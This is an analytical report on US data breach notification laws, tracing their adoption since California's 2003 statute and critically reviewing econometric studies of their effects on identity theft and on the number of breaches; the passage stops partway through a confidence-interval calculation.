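# What data breach notification laws achieved, and what that implies for AI incident reporting

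## What breach notification laws require and how their effects can be measured

A data breach notification law requires an organisation to tell people when someone has obtained their personal data without permission. California's law, the first, took effect in July 2003, and by 2018 every other US state had its own. Congress never passed a general equivalent, but federal rules impose similar duties on holders of health data, publicly traded companies and operators of critical infrastructure (Kesari 2024). Legislators hoped above all to reduce identity theft, in which a criminal uses another person's details to open accounts, borrow money or commit other frauds. Researchers who have tested the laws disagree about whether they reduced it. Their disagreement now matters outside data protection because several governments have begun to require AI developers to report incidents.

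### How the laws spread

Chance played a large part in the passage of California's law. Joseph Simitian, then a first-term member of the State Assembly, described its origins in a talk printed in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Security Breach Notification Six Years Later* (2009). Less than 48 hours before the deadline for new bills, a lawyer advising him on privacy suggested adding a duty to notify people of breaches. A second adviser thought the duty might at least be useful as a concession in negotiations. The bill passed the Assembly with 41 votes, the minimum needed. Then the state disclosed that hackers had entered one of its databases on 5 April 2002 and gained access to the records of about 265,000 state employees, including all 120 legislators. Officials had taken a month to discover the intrusion and another two weeks to tell anyone. At the end of August the Assembly approved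 the notification duty unanimously and without debate.

No other state followed until 2005. In February of that year ChoicePoint, a Georgia company that sold identity checks to insurers and other businesses, disclosed that criminals posing as legitimate customers had gained access to its files. According to the Associated Press' *ChoicePoint Struck by ID Theft Crime Ring* (2005), the company warned 35,000 people in California, where the law required it, and then another 110,000 elsewhere. ChoicePoint said it wrote to the second group because sheriff's investigators had provided new information that the fraud ring was national, but Pew Charitable Trusts' *California law on id theft seen as model* (2005) reported that the company agreed to do so only after the attorneys general of 19 states pressed it. Claims Journal (2007) reported that ChoicePoint used the California law as its guide for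 the nationwide mailing.

By April 2005, 26 states were considering laws of their own. Gara and Coghill, who sponsored Alaska's *HB 226*, complained that ChoicePoint had known of the breach for months before it told 251 Alaskans, and said they had modelled their bill on California's law. Alaska had no law in force until 2009, but other states moved faster. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti's *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* counts eight adoptions in 2005, 19 in 2006, and 45 states by the end of 2009. The last two states, South Dakota and Alabama, enacted their laws a week apart in March 2018, according to McDonald Hopkins' *50 out of 50*. Alabama's took effect on 1 June (Hunton, *Alabama Becomes Final State to Enact Data Breach Notification Law*).

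### What a typical law contains

Most later breach notification laws keep the structure of California's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002). Each lists the data it covers, sets a trigger (the condition that makes an event reportable), names the people the organisation must tell, sets a time limit and provides a means of enforcement. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a Californian consumer group, publishes the best current guide, *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026), which surveys statutes in force on 1 January 2026. The table compares California's original law with its current one and with Wyoming's, which is much narrower.

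| | California, 2003 | California, 2026 | Wyoming, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Name plus Social Security number, driver's licence or state ID number, or account number with its access code | Adds other government IDs, medical, health insurance, biometric and genetic data, licence plate data, and online logins | Name plus any of 12 items, including government IDs, medical data and biometric data |
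| Trigger | An unauthorised person acquires unencrypted data | Unchanged in substance | Misuse has occurred or is reasonably likely |
| Who must be told | Affected residents | Affected residents, and the attorney general if there are more than 500 | Affected residents |
| Deadline | "Most expedient time possible" | 30 days for businesses | "Most expedient time possible" |
| Enforcement | Injured customers may sue for damages; courts may issue injunctions | Civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation; people who lost money may sue | The attorney general may sue |

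Coverage has widened unevenly since 2003. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse counts 24 jurisdictions, out of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, that explicitly cover medical information, 22 that cover biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, and only nine that cover paper records. The laws generally exempt encrypted data unless the intruder also obtained the key.

The laws differ most in principle on what triggers the duty to notify. California requires notification whenever an unauthorised person acquires the data, whether or not anyone is likely to suffer harm. Many other states apply a harm threshold, under which organisations must notify people only if harm has occurred or is likely. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) lists such an exception in 30 of the 51 laws. A harm threshold spares people unnecessary letters, but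 it leaves the assessment of harm to the breached organisation, which has the most to lose from sending them. To limit the temptation not to notify, Alaska requires a firm that decides against notifying its customers to document the decision and inform the attorney general in writing. The state keeps those filings confidential.

Privacy Rights Clearinghouse finds that 36 jurisdictions now require notice of a breach to the attorney general or another state agency as well as to the people affected, but only 21 publish breach notifications on a searchable public site. A contractor that only stores data for another company usually has to notify that company, which then notifies the people affected.

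Most laws still set no fixed deadline, with 31 jurisdictions using phrases such as "without unreasonable delay". Of the 20 that give a number, five allow 30 days, ten allow 45 and five allow 60. California adopted its 30-day limit in a 2025 amendment, which also gives businesses 15 days after notifying consumers to file with the attorney general. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse estimates that about 10 percent of Californian notifications from 2020 to 2025 would have met a 30-day limit. The true share is probably higher, because the estimate counts from the date of the breach, while the legal limit runs from the date the business discovers it.

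Penalties are small for the largest firms. Alaska can fine a business up to $500 for each resident it failed to notify, to a maximum of $50,000. West Virginia allows up to $150,000 per breach, but only for repeated and wilful violations. In 24 jurisdictions people can sue under the law themselves, often within tight limits, such as Alaska's $500 cap on economic damages. Six jurisdictions require the breached organisation to pay for credit monitoring or identity theft protection.

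Other rules govern large parts of the economy. Forty-two jurisdictions exempt financial institutions that comply with the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy, and 33 exempt organisations that comply with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Banks report security incidents to federal regulators, who do not publish the reports, so breaches at banks are hard for outside researchers to see.

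### How the laws were meant to work

California's legislators wrote the simplest rationale into their bill, which is that victims of identity theft must act quickly to limit the damage and so need to learn quickly that an unauthorized person may have their data. A person who receives a letter can alert a bank, close unused accounts or place a freeze on a credit report. A freeze stops new lenders from checking the report, which in practice stops a thief from opening an account that requires such a check. It does not stop a thief from using an existing account. If warnings work in this way, the harm that follows each breach should fall, even if the number of breaches stays the same.

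Simitian also wanted organisations to improve their security, and he expected "shame and cost" to move them. Without a duty to disclose, much of the damage from a breach falls on people who never find out which company lost their data, so the company has little reason to spend money on preventing another. Disclosure shifts part of the expense back to the company, which pays for letters, call centres and perhaps credit monitoring, and may lose customers. Romanosky and colleagues point out that firms that have never had a breach should also have this incentive, since they too would like to avoid the expense. Vaaler and Greenwood add the hope that customers would learn which firms protect data well and choose them. If the laws improve security, the number or size of breaches should fall.

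California's breach notification law only later gave the state a way to learn from breaches. The 2003 law required no notice to any official, so the state had no collection of breach letters to search for patterns. Simitian argued in his 2009 talk that sending the state a copy would help police, legislators and security specialists understand the problem. *California blazes trail again with enhanced breach alert law* (Kaplan, 2011) reported the signing of a bill to require this, which the previous administration had vetoed twice. From January 2012, organisations had to send the attorney general a copy of the notice for any breach affecting more than 500 Californians. What officials and researchers learn from these reports also helps people outside California, because a hospital in Ohio can fix a weakness revealed in a Californian filing. Comparing states is therefore a poor way to detect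 this benefit.

Some critics disputed this reasoning. Fred Cate, quoted by Romanosky and colleagues, argued that a letter is too little if a breach causes real harm and a waste of money if it doesn't. But a warning can be worth sending when harm is uncertain and the recipient can easily prevent it. The benefit of a notice still depends heavily on the recipient acting on it, and Cate also warned that people who receive too many notices may stop reading them. Thomas Lenard and Paul Rubin objected to the argument about incentives, saying that banks, card issuers and merchants already bore most of the cost of identity theft, so the laws had little cost left to shift.

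### Comparing states that acted with states that had not

Comparing a state's identity theft reports before and after it passed a notification law cannot isolate the law's effect, because reports rose nationwide. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, received about 154,000 reports of identity theft in 2002 and 266,000 in 2009, so almost any state would look worse after passing a law. Comparing states with and without laws in a single year cannot isolate the effect either, because states had different levels of identity theft before any of them passed a law.

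Most of the research therefore uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in places that adopted a law with the change over the same period in places that did not. In an invented example, State A's law takes effect between the first year and the second, and State B has no law. The figures are identity thefts per 100,000 people.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
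| State A | 80 | 90 | +10 |
| State B | 70 | 85 | +15 |

Identity theft rose in State A, and in the second year it was still more common there than in State B. But it rose by less:

(90 − 80) − (85 − 70) = −5

If State A would have seen the same rise of 15 without its law, the law prevented five thefts per 100,000 people. Economists call that condition the parallel trends assumption. Researchers can't check it directly because they can't observe State A in the second year without the law, but they can compare trends in earlier years. Vaaler and Greenwood track adopting states from four years before their laws to see whether their trends already differed from those of other states. Similar earlier trends make the assumption more believable but don't prove it.

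With fifty states there is more to work with. The states passed similar laws in different years, a pattern called staggered adoption, and a regression can pool all the comparisons at once. In its basic form the equation is

Y(s,t) = θ(s) + λ(t) + β × Law(s,t) + error

where Y is the outcome in state s at time t, and Law equals 1 if the state has a law in force and 0 if it does not. The term θ(s) absorbs whatever is permanently different about a state, such as California's size. The term λ(t) absorbs whatever happens to all states at once, such as a national wave of fraud. What remains is β, the estimated effect of having a law, which plays the part of the −5 in the example.

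The method would mislead if states passed laws because their identity theft was getting worse. Romanosky and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that states with more identity theft did not act sooner. They also cite Simitian's account of a last-minute suggestion and lucky timing as evidence that chance plays a large part in when a law passes. That is persuasive for California but less so for the 27 states that acted in 2005 and 2006, after the same scandal. The rush also left few states for comparison. By the end of 2009, only Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi, New Mexico and South Dakota had no law, and as a group they had the lowest rates of identity theft to begin with. With fewer states lacking a law, the regression relies more on comparing late adopters with early ones, which distorts the estimate if the effect of a law grows or fades over time.

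Studies disagree about the dates of some state laws. Romanosky and colleagues date the Florida and Texas laws to 2005, whereas Vaaler and Greenwood give 2014 for Florida and 2009 for Texas. They also differ on Connecticut and Vermont. The later dates are probably when earlier statutes were rewritten. If so, a study that uses them counts several years under a law as years without one, which will tend to shrink any effect it finds.

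An estimate also needs a measure of its uncertainty. Identity theft varies for many reasons, so a gap of five between two states could easily be due to chance. With data from many states and years, researchers can calculate a standard error, which measures how far chance alone would typically move the estimate. The 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate and shows the range of effects compatible with the data. (Strictly, if researchers repeated the study many times, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true effect.) An estimate of −5 with a standard error of 1 has an interval from about −7 to −3, which excludes zero. With a standard error of 4, the interval runs from about −13 to +3. Researchers often report the second result as "no significant effect", but it is compatible with a large reduction as well as with none.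 Only a narrow interval around zero is good evidence that a law did little. Romanosky and colleagues estimate that the laws reduced identity theft by 5.7 percent, with an interval from 1.7 to 9.8 percent.

A confidence interval accounts only for random error. If the records are skewed or the comparison states are poorly chosen, more data will narrow the interval without correcting the estimate. Research on breach laws has trouble with both the records and the comparison states.

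### The reporting effect

Without a notification law, a firm that loses data can often keep quiet. Once a state passes one, the firm must disclose the breach, which then enters the statistics. Recorded breaches therefore rise even if actual breaches do not, and this rise is the reporting effect. Suppose State A has 100 breaches in the year before its law takes effect, and the public hears about 20 of them. The law reduces breaches to 80 the next year, but firms now disclose 60 of them, so the recorded number triples even though actual breaches have fallen by a fifth.

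Difference-in-differences does not remove the problem, because disclosure jumps in State A when its law takes effect but not in State B. In the regression, that jump is indistinguishable from an effect of the law. The term for each year removes only those improvements in record-keeping that happen nationwide at the same time.

Much of the research on breach numbers relies on a public list of reported breaches that Privacy Rights Clearinghouse has collected since 2005. Many of its entries come from state agencies, and Vaaler and Greenwood found that 14 states began to publish breach reports at some point between 2005 and 2019. Some did so when their laws took effect, but California started in 2012, nine years after its law. The artificial rise in recorded breaches can therefore appear when the law takes effect, when the state begins publishing reports years later, or partly at each point.

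Romanosky and colleagues studied identity theft because they concluded that counting breaches directly was unlikely to yield anything useful. That helps, since victims could complain to the FTC with or without a breach law. But a breach law can still increase reporting, because someone who has just received a breach letter is more likely to check a bank statement, notice a fraud and report it. The researchers tried to correct for this by counting how often two newspapers in each state used the phrase "identity theft", though press coverage is a rough proxy for breach letters.

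### The residence problem

A breach notification law protects a state's residents, wherever the firm holding their data is located. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *California Security Breach Notification Law Goes into Effect July 1, 2003* (2003) told organisations that they had to notify Californian customers "regardless of geographic location". Romanosky and colleagues give the example of an Oregon retailer that loses data on Californians and must notify them under California's law. From July 2003, a company with customers across the country therefore had to disclose breaches of Californians' data, whatever its home state required. If it kept all its records in one system, it could hardly improve security for the Californian records alone.

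Notification letters also went to people outside California, as Simitian had hoped. He reasoned that a company with a hacked national database would find it embarrassing to warn only its Californian customers. ChoicePoint sent 110,000 letters to people in other states.

This is a problem for difference-in-differences, which assumes that State A's law has no effect in State B. In the invented example, suppose that without any law both states' figures would have risen by 18, to 98 in State A and 88 in State B. The law cuts State A's figure by 8, to 90. It also leads national firms to improve their security everywhere, which cuts State B's figure by 3, to 85. These are the same data as in the earlier table, so the method again gives −5, although the law's effect was −8 in State A and −3 in State B. In the extreme case, where every firm responds to the first state's law and treats all its customers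 alike, the estimate would be zero however well the law worked, because the regression would count the whole improvement as a change over time common to both states.

The same problem affects the breach records. Vaaler and Greenwood warn that their data may assign every record lost in a breach to the state where the firm has its headquarters. The 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit bureau based in Georgia, exposed the financial information of 147 million people, most of whom lived in other states. A study that assigned all their records to Georgia would be testing Georgia's law mostly on people who lived elsewhere.

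How much this matters depends on how many breaches are local. Romanosky and colleagues argue that many are, because a breach at a school, hospital, community college or state motor vehicle department usually affects people in one state, and even a national chain may lose only the records of employees in a single state. States without a law are a reasonable comparison for organisations like these, but since 2003 they have not been one for a bank or retailer with customers in all fifty states.

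## Studies of identity theft before and after the laws

At a June 2008 workshop at Dartmouth College, Romanosky and colleagues presented what they believed was the first test of whether breach notification laws reduce identity theft. They found no significant effect. By 2011, with three more years of data, they had concluded that the laws reduced identity theft by about 6 percent. Vaaler and Greenwood later obtained nearly the same figure for 2005 to 2010, but found no significant effect for 2005 to 2019. All these results are based on complaints that victims send to the FTC.

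### From no effect to 6 percent

The 2008 version covered 2002 to 2006, and 28 states had laws in force by the end of that period. The FTC published only annual totals, so the researchers obtained monthly figures under the Freedom of Information Act. They grouped these into half-years, the shortest period in which they expected a law to have a visible effect. That gave them 510 observations for the 50 states and the District of Columbia. They used the difference-in-differences equation above, controlling for each state's income, unemployment and population, other kinds of fraud, and laws that let people freeze their credit reports or get free copies.

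On average, the FTC received about 30 identity theft complaints per 100,000 people in each half-year. Romanosky and colleagues estimated that a notification law reduced this rate by 0.03 complaints, with a standard error of 0.63. The 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from a fall of about 4 percent to a rise of about 4 percent. The study ruled out a large effect on total complaints but could not distinguish a small reduction from none.

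Some readers drew a stronger conclusion. Bank Technology News, a trade publication, ran the headline "Study: Data Breach Laws Don't Reduce ID Theft". A blog post of May 2008, *Please read more carefully*, objected that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, and that the data might be too poor to show an effect. A commenter replied that absence of evidence is evidence of absence, though not proof. The commenter was right in this case, because the study made a large effect on total identity theft unlikely. Cate, in *Information Security Breaches*, cited the result in arguing that breach notices were a poor response to identity fraud. He also cited a federal review of the 24 largest breaches reported between 2000 and mid-2005, which found evidence of true identity theft after only one.

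Romanosky and colleagues' estimate grew as they added data. Schneier (2009), in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, described a version covering 2002 to 2007 that found a 2 percent reduction in identity theft. The next draft extended the data to the end of 2009, left out the District of Columbia and had 800 observations. Its outcome was the logarithm of the number of complaints, so the coefficient of −0.057 (standard error 0.020) corresponds to a reduction of roughly 6 percent. The version published in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management* in 2011 gives 6.1 percent.

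Romanosky's *Evaluating Data Breach Disclosure Laws* (2011) explains that the extra years provided more observations and gave companies time to adapt and consumers time to act. The first reason is convincing, since 17 more states had adopted laws after 2006. The second is hard to reconcile with the researchers' own finding that the laws did not become more effective over time.

The result also depends partly on how Romanosky and colleagues measured the outcome. When they used complaints per 100,000 people, as they had in 2008, the estimated reduction was about 4 percent, and the interval just reached zero. They preferred the logarithm because that regression explained 86 percent of the variation in its outcome, against 76 percent for the other, but the outcomes are different, so these percentages don't show which regression is better. A sounder reason for using logarithms is that a law probably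 prevents a similar proportion of thefts in each state rather than a similar number per 100,000 people. Using logarithms cannot explain the whole change since 2008, because the researchers had tried them then too and found no effect.

### Checks on the result

Romanosky and colleagues repeated their analysis leaving out each state in turn, and then each year from 2005 to 2009, and found that no single state or year was responsible for their finding. The states whose removal mattered most were generally ones that had never adopted a law, such as Alabama and South Dakota, which is unsurprising because so few comparison states were left. The estimate also held when the researchers added their count of newspaper stories about identity theft.

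They gave most attention to the timing of the laws. They found that states with more identity theft did not act sooner, and did not pass a bill faster once it was filed, although passage took from less than a month to almost two years. These tests compare levels of identity theft, which the regression already allows for. It would be a more serious problem if states acted when identity theft was rising unusually fast. In the draft's own chart, the states that adopted laws in 2005 had the largest increases in identity theft both before and after adoption. Vaaler and Greenwood found no difference in trends before adoption, but their data begin in 2005 and so include almost nothing from before the first wave of laws.

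One of the checks could not have failed. To allow for thefts that cross state lines, Romanosky and colleagues weighted each state's complaints by a measure of its trade with other states in 2002. The estimate stayed at exactly −0.057, with the same standard error, and they took this as support. But each state's weight is the same in every period, and

log(weight × complaints) = log(weight) + log(complaints)

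so the weighting only adds a fixed amount to each state's figures. The term for each state absorbs that amount, and the estimate has to come out the same. The check therefore does nothing to address the residence problem.

The 2008 version has a more useful test of effects across state lines. If a law made firms improve their security for customers in nearby states too, a state should have fewer complaints when its neighbours have laws. Instead, Romanosky and colleagues found that a state whose neighbours all had laws received about three more complaints per 100,000 people per half-year than it would have if none did. Publicity about breaches may have crossed borders and encouraged people to complain, or identity theft may have been rising across whole regions.

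The later draft also suggests that the laws worked mainly in urban states. Complaints fell by roughly 10 percent in states where the urban share of the population was above the average of 68.8 percent. In other states they fell by about 1 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero. Romanosky and colleagues had expected a larger effect in urban states because victim surveys find more identity theft in urban areas. A higher rate of theft gives a law more thefts to prevent, but it does not explain why the law should prevent a larger proportion of them. The 2008 version found no larger effect in urban states than in others. It found weak evidence of an effect in richer states, but this disappeared in the later draft. These subgroup results deserve little weight because they changed so much as data were added.

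The researchers found no added benefit from stricter laws. They counted a law as strict if it required notice whenever someone acquired the data, covered government bodies and data brokers as well as other businesses, and let affected people sue. They report 11 strict laws but list only nine. They also leave out the estimate, so readers can't tell how large an advantage the test might have missed. With so few strict laws, the test could have missed a large one.

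### What the 5.7 percent measures

Romanosky and colleagues describe the 5.7 percent as a fall in identity theft caused by data breaches, and the journal version describes its 6.1 percent in the same way. But their data covered identity theft of every kind, including thefts that began with a stolen wallet or a dishonest relative. They argue that the estimate isolates the effect on breach-related theft all the same. Let Y be all identity thefts, y₁ those caused by breaches and y₂ the rest, so that Y = y₁ + y₂. Suppose that a law changes the average number of breach-related thefts by β₁ and has no effect on the others. Then

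average of Y = (β₀ + average of y₂) + β₁ × Law

where β₀ is the average number of breach-related thefts without a law. Thefts with other causes raise the constant in brackets but do not alter β₁. They make the estimate less precise without biasing it.

This argument is correct for numbers of thefts. It does not hold for logarithms or percentages, as an invented example shows.

| | Thefts without the law | Thefts with the law | Change in number | Change in percent |
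|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by breaches | 25 | 20 | −5 | −20% |
| Other causes | 75 | 75 | 0 | 0% |
| All identity theft | 100 | 95 | −5 | −5% |

Suppose breaches cause 25 of every 100 identity thefts, and a notification law prevents five of those 25. The law then reduces breach-related thefts by 20 percent but all thefts by only 5 percent. A regression on the logarithm of all thefts would estimate the 5 percent reduction. Dividing that estimate by the share of thefts that breaches cause, here a quarter, gives the effect on breach-related theft.

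The 5.7 percent is therefore a fall in all reported identity theft. If the laws affected only theft that began with firms, that kind of theft must have fallen by much more. Romanosky and colleagues cite three estimates of the share of identity thefts that began with firms: 12 percent from a telephone survey for the FTC, 26.5 percent from a study of Secret Service cases, and 35 percent from a survey by the research company Javelin. Dividing 5.7 by these shares gives a fall of 48, 22 or 16 percent in such thefts.

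The shares are very rough. In the FTC's survey, 56 percent of victims did not know how the thief had obtained their details. If all those cases had begun with firms, firms' share would be 68 percent and the implied fall in those thefts only 8 percent. But many thefts that begin with a firm do not involve a breach that requires a notification letter. Javelin's 35 percent includes 15 points for corrupt employees, 7 for misuse of details from a purchase and 7 for other routes. Only 6 points were for data stolen from a company that handled the victim's finances. If the laws affected only thefts of that last kind, they would have had to eliminate almost all of them to reduce total identity theft by 5.7 percent.

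A fall of a fifth or more in breach-related theft would be surprisingly large for laws that work largely through letters. According to Romanosky and colleagues, fewer than 10 percent of the people ChoicePoint warned accepted its offer of free credit monitoring. Better security at firms could have contributed, but the draft doesn't measure it. The true effect may well be smaller than 5.7 percent. Schneier suggested that the effect was small because most identity theft began with a compromised home or work computer. The surveys don't support this explanation, since they attribute only 2 to 4 percent of cases to computers, phishing and the internet, though about half of all cases had no known cause.

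The confusion over what the estimate measures also affects the calculations of money saved. The draft multiplies the average number of complaints per year, 238,791, by the average amount stolen from each victim, $6,383, and takes 5.7 percent of the result to get $86.9 million a year, with a range from about $25 million to $150 million. Using the journal's 6.1 percent, Romanosky and colleagues give $93 million. Both calculations treat the estimate as a fall in all reported theft. Romanosky's *Evaluating Data Breach Disclosure Laws* instead treats it as a fall in breach-related theft only. It starts from $40 billion of losses to identity theft, assumes that breaches caused 20 percent of them, and takes 6 percent of that share to get $480 million.

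If the estimate is right, the $86.9 million is also too low, because it counts only thefts that victims reported to the FTC. Javelin's figures imply that all identity theft in 2005 cost $56 billion, and 5.7 percent of that would be about $3.2 billion. Little of any such saving would go directly to victims, because they bore only $422 of the average loss. None of these figures is net of what firms spent on complying with the laws.

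### How well complaints measure identity theft

The FTC's complaint counts were the only figures on identity theft that covered every state over several years. Because one federal agency collected them, differences in how states record crime could not distort comparisons between states. But few victims complain to the FTC. Surveys that Romanosky and colleagues cite put the number of victims in 2005 at 8 to 9 million, while the FTC received about 249,000 complaints, or roughly three for every 100 victims.

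The fraction of victims who complained also changed. In the FTC's surveys, the number of victims fell from 10 million in 2002 to 8.3 million in 2005, and Javelin found a similar decline. Over the same period, complaints rose from 155,000 to 249,000. Complaints therefore moved in the opposite direction from the surveys, although the trends are consistent according to the later draft. If these figures are right, victims became about twice as likely to complain within three years.

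As Romanosky and colleagues point out, a change in reporting common to all states would not bias their estimate. But the change would have to be nearly the same in every state. If, by 2009, victims in states with laws had become 6 percent less likely to complain than victims elsewhere, relative to each group's starting rate, that difference would produce the entire estimated effect. It would still be small compared with a doubling. A difference of the same size in the other direction would hide half of a true reduction of about 12 percent.

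The estimate is more likely to understate the reduction than to overstate it, because breach letters may lead to more complaints (the reporting effect). There is a hint of this effect in the 2008 version, where complaints were about 4 percent higher than expected six months after a law took effect, but not at 12 or 18 months. The rise did not reappear in the later draft. The estimate could still overstate the reduction if victims who have received a letter with a helpline number from their bank or former employer call that number instead of contacting the FTC.

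Complaints also over-represent serious cases. The Bureau of Justice Statistics found that about 45 percent of victims in 2005 had an existing credit card misused, but these cases made up only 11 or 12 percent of complaints to the FTC. Victims of a fraudulent card payment can often settle the matter with their bank. Cases in which a thief opened a new account or used the victim's identity in some other way therefore make up a larger share of complaints than of all identity theft. A credit freeze can prevent some of these thefts, so the laws may have reduced complaints by a larger percentage than they reduced identity theft as a whole. Because so few complaints involve existing cards, they provide little evidence about whether the laws reduced ordinary card fraud.

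### The longer record

Vaaler and Greenwood repeated the analysis with annual figures and their own dates for the laws. For 2005 to 2010 they estimated a reduction of 5.2 percent, close to the earlier result. When they extended the data to 2019, by which time every state had a law, the estimate fell to 3.1 percent and was no longer statistically significant. The table shows the main estimates on a common scale.

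| Study | Years | Change in complaints | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanosky and colleagues, 2008 version | 2002–2006 | −0.1% | −4.2% to +4.0% |
| Romanosky and colleagues, later draft, complaints per person | 2002–2009 | −4.1% | −8.5% to +0.2% |
| Romanosky and colleagues, later draft, logarithm of complaints | 2002–2009 | −5.7% | −9.8% to −1.7% |
| Vaaler and Greenwood | 2005–2010 | −5.2% | −9.3% to −1.1% |
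| Vaaler and Greenwood | 2005–2019 | −3.1% | −8.6% to +2.4% |

The results conflict less than their summaries suggest, because a reduction of about 3 percent lies within every interval in the table. The longer study does not refute the shorter ones, since its interval includes both 5.2 and 5.7 percent. However, the studies share much of their data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

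Vaaler and Greenwood nevertheless conclude that the laws have done little to reduce identity theft in the long term, and they describe most of their null results as precise. Their test of precision is very lenient, because it treats an effect as negligible if it is smaller than 36 percent of the outcome's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the figures vary. The number of complaints varies enormously between states, mainly because their populations differ so much. In the data that Romanosky and colleagues used, the logarithm of complaints had a standard deviation of 1.32, and 36 percent of that corresponds to a fall of about 38 percent in complaints. If Vaaler and Greenwood's longer data vary similarly, a law that prevented a third of all reported identity theft would have counted as having no meaningful effect.

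The long-run estimate may be smaller because people stopped paying attention. Schneier observed that ChoicePoint's breach was big news in 2005, but that breaches soon became so common that newspapers lost interest, which weakened the public shaming the laws relied on. Romanosky and colleagues found a significant reduction of 3 percent one year after adoption, but no significant reduction at 18 months. They suggested that people took more care for a while and then began to ignore the letters.

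The evidence for fading is weak, however. The estimated reduction at 18 months was 2.4 percent, and the difference between that and 3 percent is well within the margin of error. The test also seems to be flawed. The researchers say their last category covers laws in force for 18 months or longer, but it contains only 5 percent of the observations, about as many as the categories for six months and one year. It probably covers a single half-year. If so, the regression grouped older laws with states that had no law at all, and it cannot show whether their effect faded.

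Vaaler and Greenwood also estimated the effect separately for each year after adoption. The estimated reduction grew from about 3 percent after one year to 7 percent after four and 10 percent after ten. But the uncertainty grew faster than the estimate, and by the tenth year the interval ran from a fall of about 30 percent to a rise of about 17 percent. These figures give no reason to think that the effect wore off, though they can't establish that the laws became more effective.

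The shortage of comparison states is a better explanation. Vaaler and Greenwood list only eight states as adopting laws after 2010, and three of those, Connecticut, Florida and Vermont, probably had earlier laws. So the nine extra years of data cover perhaps five new laws. Even these may have changed little. When Alabama's law took effect in 2018, firms with customers in other states had already been sending breach letters for years.

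Vaaler and Greenwood broke down the comparisons for their study of breached records, which used the same states, years and dates. Only 15 percent of the weight fell on comparisons with states that did not yet have a law. The rest fell on comparisons with states that already had one, which are misleading if a law's effect grows over time. Suppose a new law reduces identity theft by 5 percent in State B, while an older law in State A, the comparison state, reduces it by a further 5 percent over the same years. Because identity theft falls equally in both states, the regression would estimate that the new law had no effect. This may be why the overall estimate of 3.1 percent is smaller than the estimate for each year after adoption.

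Vaaler and Greenwood judged that the weighting had not biased their results. They also applied a newer method, developed by the economists Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna, that avoids using states with older laws as the comparison, and again found no lasting significant effect on identity theft. This makes bias a less likely explanation for the null result, but the method cannot make up for the missing comparison states, so it does not settle whether the laws had a modest effect.

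Identity theft also changed after 2010. Vaaler and Greenwood mention the growth of online markets for stolen identities and the spread of personal information on social media. If the kinds of breaches the laws cover came to cause a smaller share of identity theft, the same percentage reduction in breach-related theft would reduce the total by less. Their data do not record the cause of each theft, so they could not test this. Changes in who complained to the FTC could also have affected the estimate if their timing differed between states.

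In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari (2024) re-examined the question by analysing the laws' provisions separately. In the abstract, reprinted by Public Citizen, he describes the effect of the basic duty to notify as small.

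## Studies of the number of breaches

Breach notification laws could reduce identity theft without preventing any breaches, if people acted on the letters they received. Researchers therefore have to count breaches to learn whether the laws also led firms to lose less data. Two groups have done so by comparing states that adopted laws in different years. Vaaler and Greenwood found no fall in breaches, but *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* (Kim, Wang and Wu, 2024) found a significant fall.

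### Two opposite results

Vaaler and Greenwood counted the breaches in each state and the District of Columbia for each year from 2005 to 2019, for a total of 765 observations. Their data came from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse list, which by January 2022 had more than 9,000 entries for firms, government agencies and other organisations. They studied the number of breaches and the number of records exposed. Their regression included the state and year terms described earlier but did not control for population or the number of firms.

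For the number of breaches they used Poisson regression, a method suited to counts, in which a coefficient β means that the expected count changes by a proportion of

e^β − 1

The coefficient for recorded breaches was −0.039 (standard error 0.117), an estimated fall of about 4 percent. The coefficient for the logarithm of the number of records exposed was 0.147 (standard error 0.699), an estimated rise of about 16 percent in records exposed. Neither result is close to statistical significance.

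They then looked for an effect in narrower groups of breaches, because early laws might have mattered more than late ones, for example, or small firms might have responded more to their own state's law than national firms did. The table converts the coefficients into percentages, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Breaches included | Change in number of breaches | Change in records exposed |
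|---|---|---|
| All, 2005–2019 | −4% (−24% to +21%) | +16% (−71% to +356%) |
| 2005–2010 only | +8% (−15% to +39%) | +17% (−76% to +456%) |
| Excluding firms in the S&P 500 | −5% (−24% to +19%) | +7% (−73% to +323%) |
| External causes, such as hacking | 0% (−26% to +35%) | +31% (−72% to +515%) |
| Internal causes, such as employee error | +11% (−18% to +49%) | +189% (−6% to +787%) |

The result closest to statistical significance is a near tripling of the records lost through internal causes. Breach notification laws are very unlikely to have made employees more careless. But organisations can easily keep quiet about their own mistakes, so a duty to disclose should increase reported losses most in this category. With so many estimates, one of this size could also be due to chance.

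Vaaler and Greenwood found no significant change when they separated health care breaches from others, or when they left out breaches reported by state attorneys general. They also found no significant change after accounting for state laws on data security at firms, data security at public agencies, and data disposal.

Kim and colleagues also used difference-in-differences, but they studied breaches at individual firms instead of state totals. They found that firms had significantly fewer breaches after the laws took effect. Both internal breaches and external cyberattacks fell. The reduction was larger among firms that relied more on sensitive customer data, operated under stricter privacy protection, or held more intangible and digital assets. The abstract of *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* gives neither the size of the reduction nor the number of firms. The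 firms were probably publicly traded, because the study also examined weaknesses in internal controls, which such companies have to disclose.

The differences between firms are some evidence that the laws caused the reduction. If firms improve their security to avoid the cost and embarrassment of notifying customers, those with the most customer data should respond most. However, firms with valuable digital assets also had growing reasons apart from the laws to invest in security during these years, and strict privacy rules may have reduced breaches directly.

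### How precise the null result is

Vaaler and Greenwood describe their findings as "precisely estimated nulls", meaning that they have shown the effect to be close to zero and not merely failed to find one. The confidence intervals don't support this. For the number of breaches, the interval is

−0.039 ± 1.96 × 0.117

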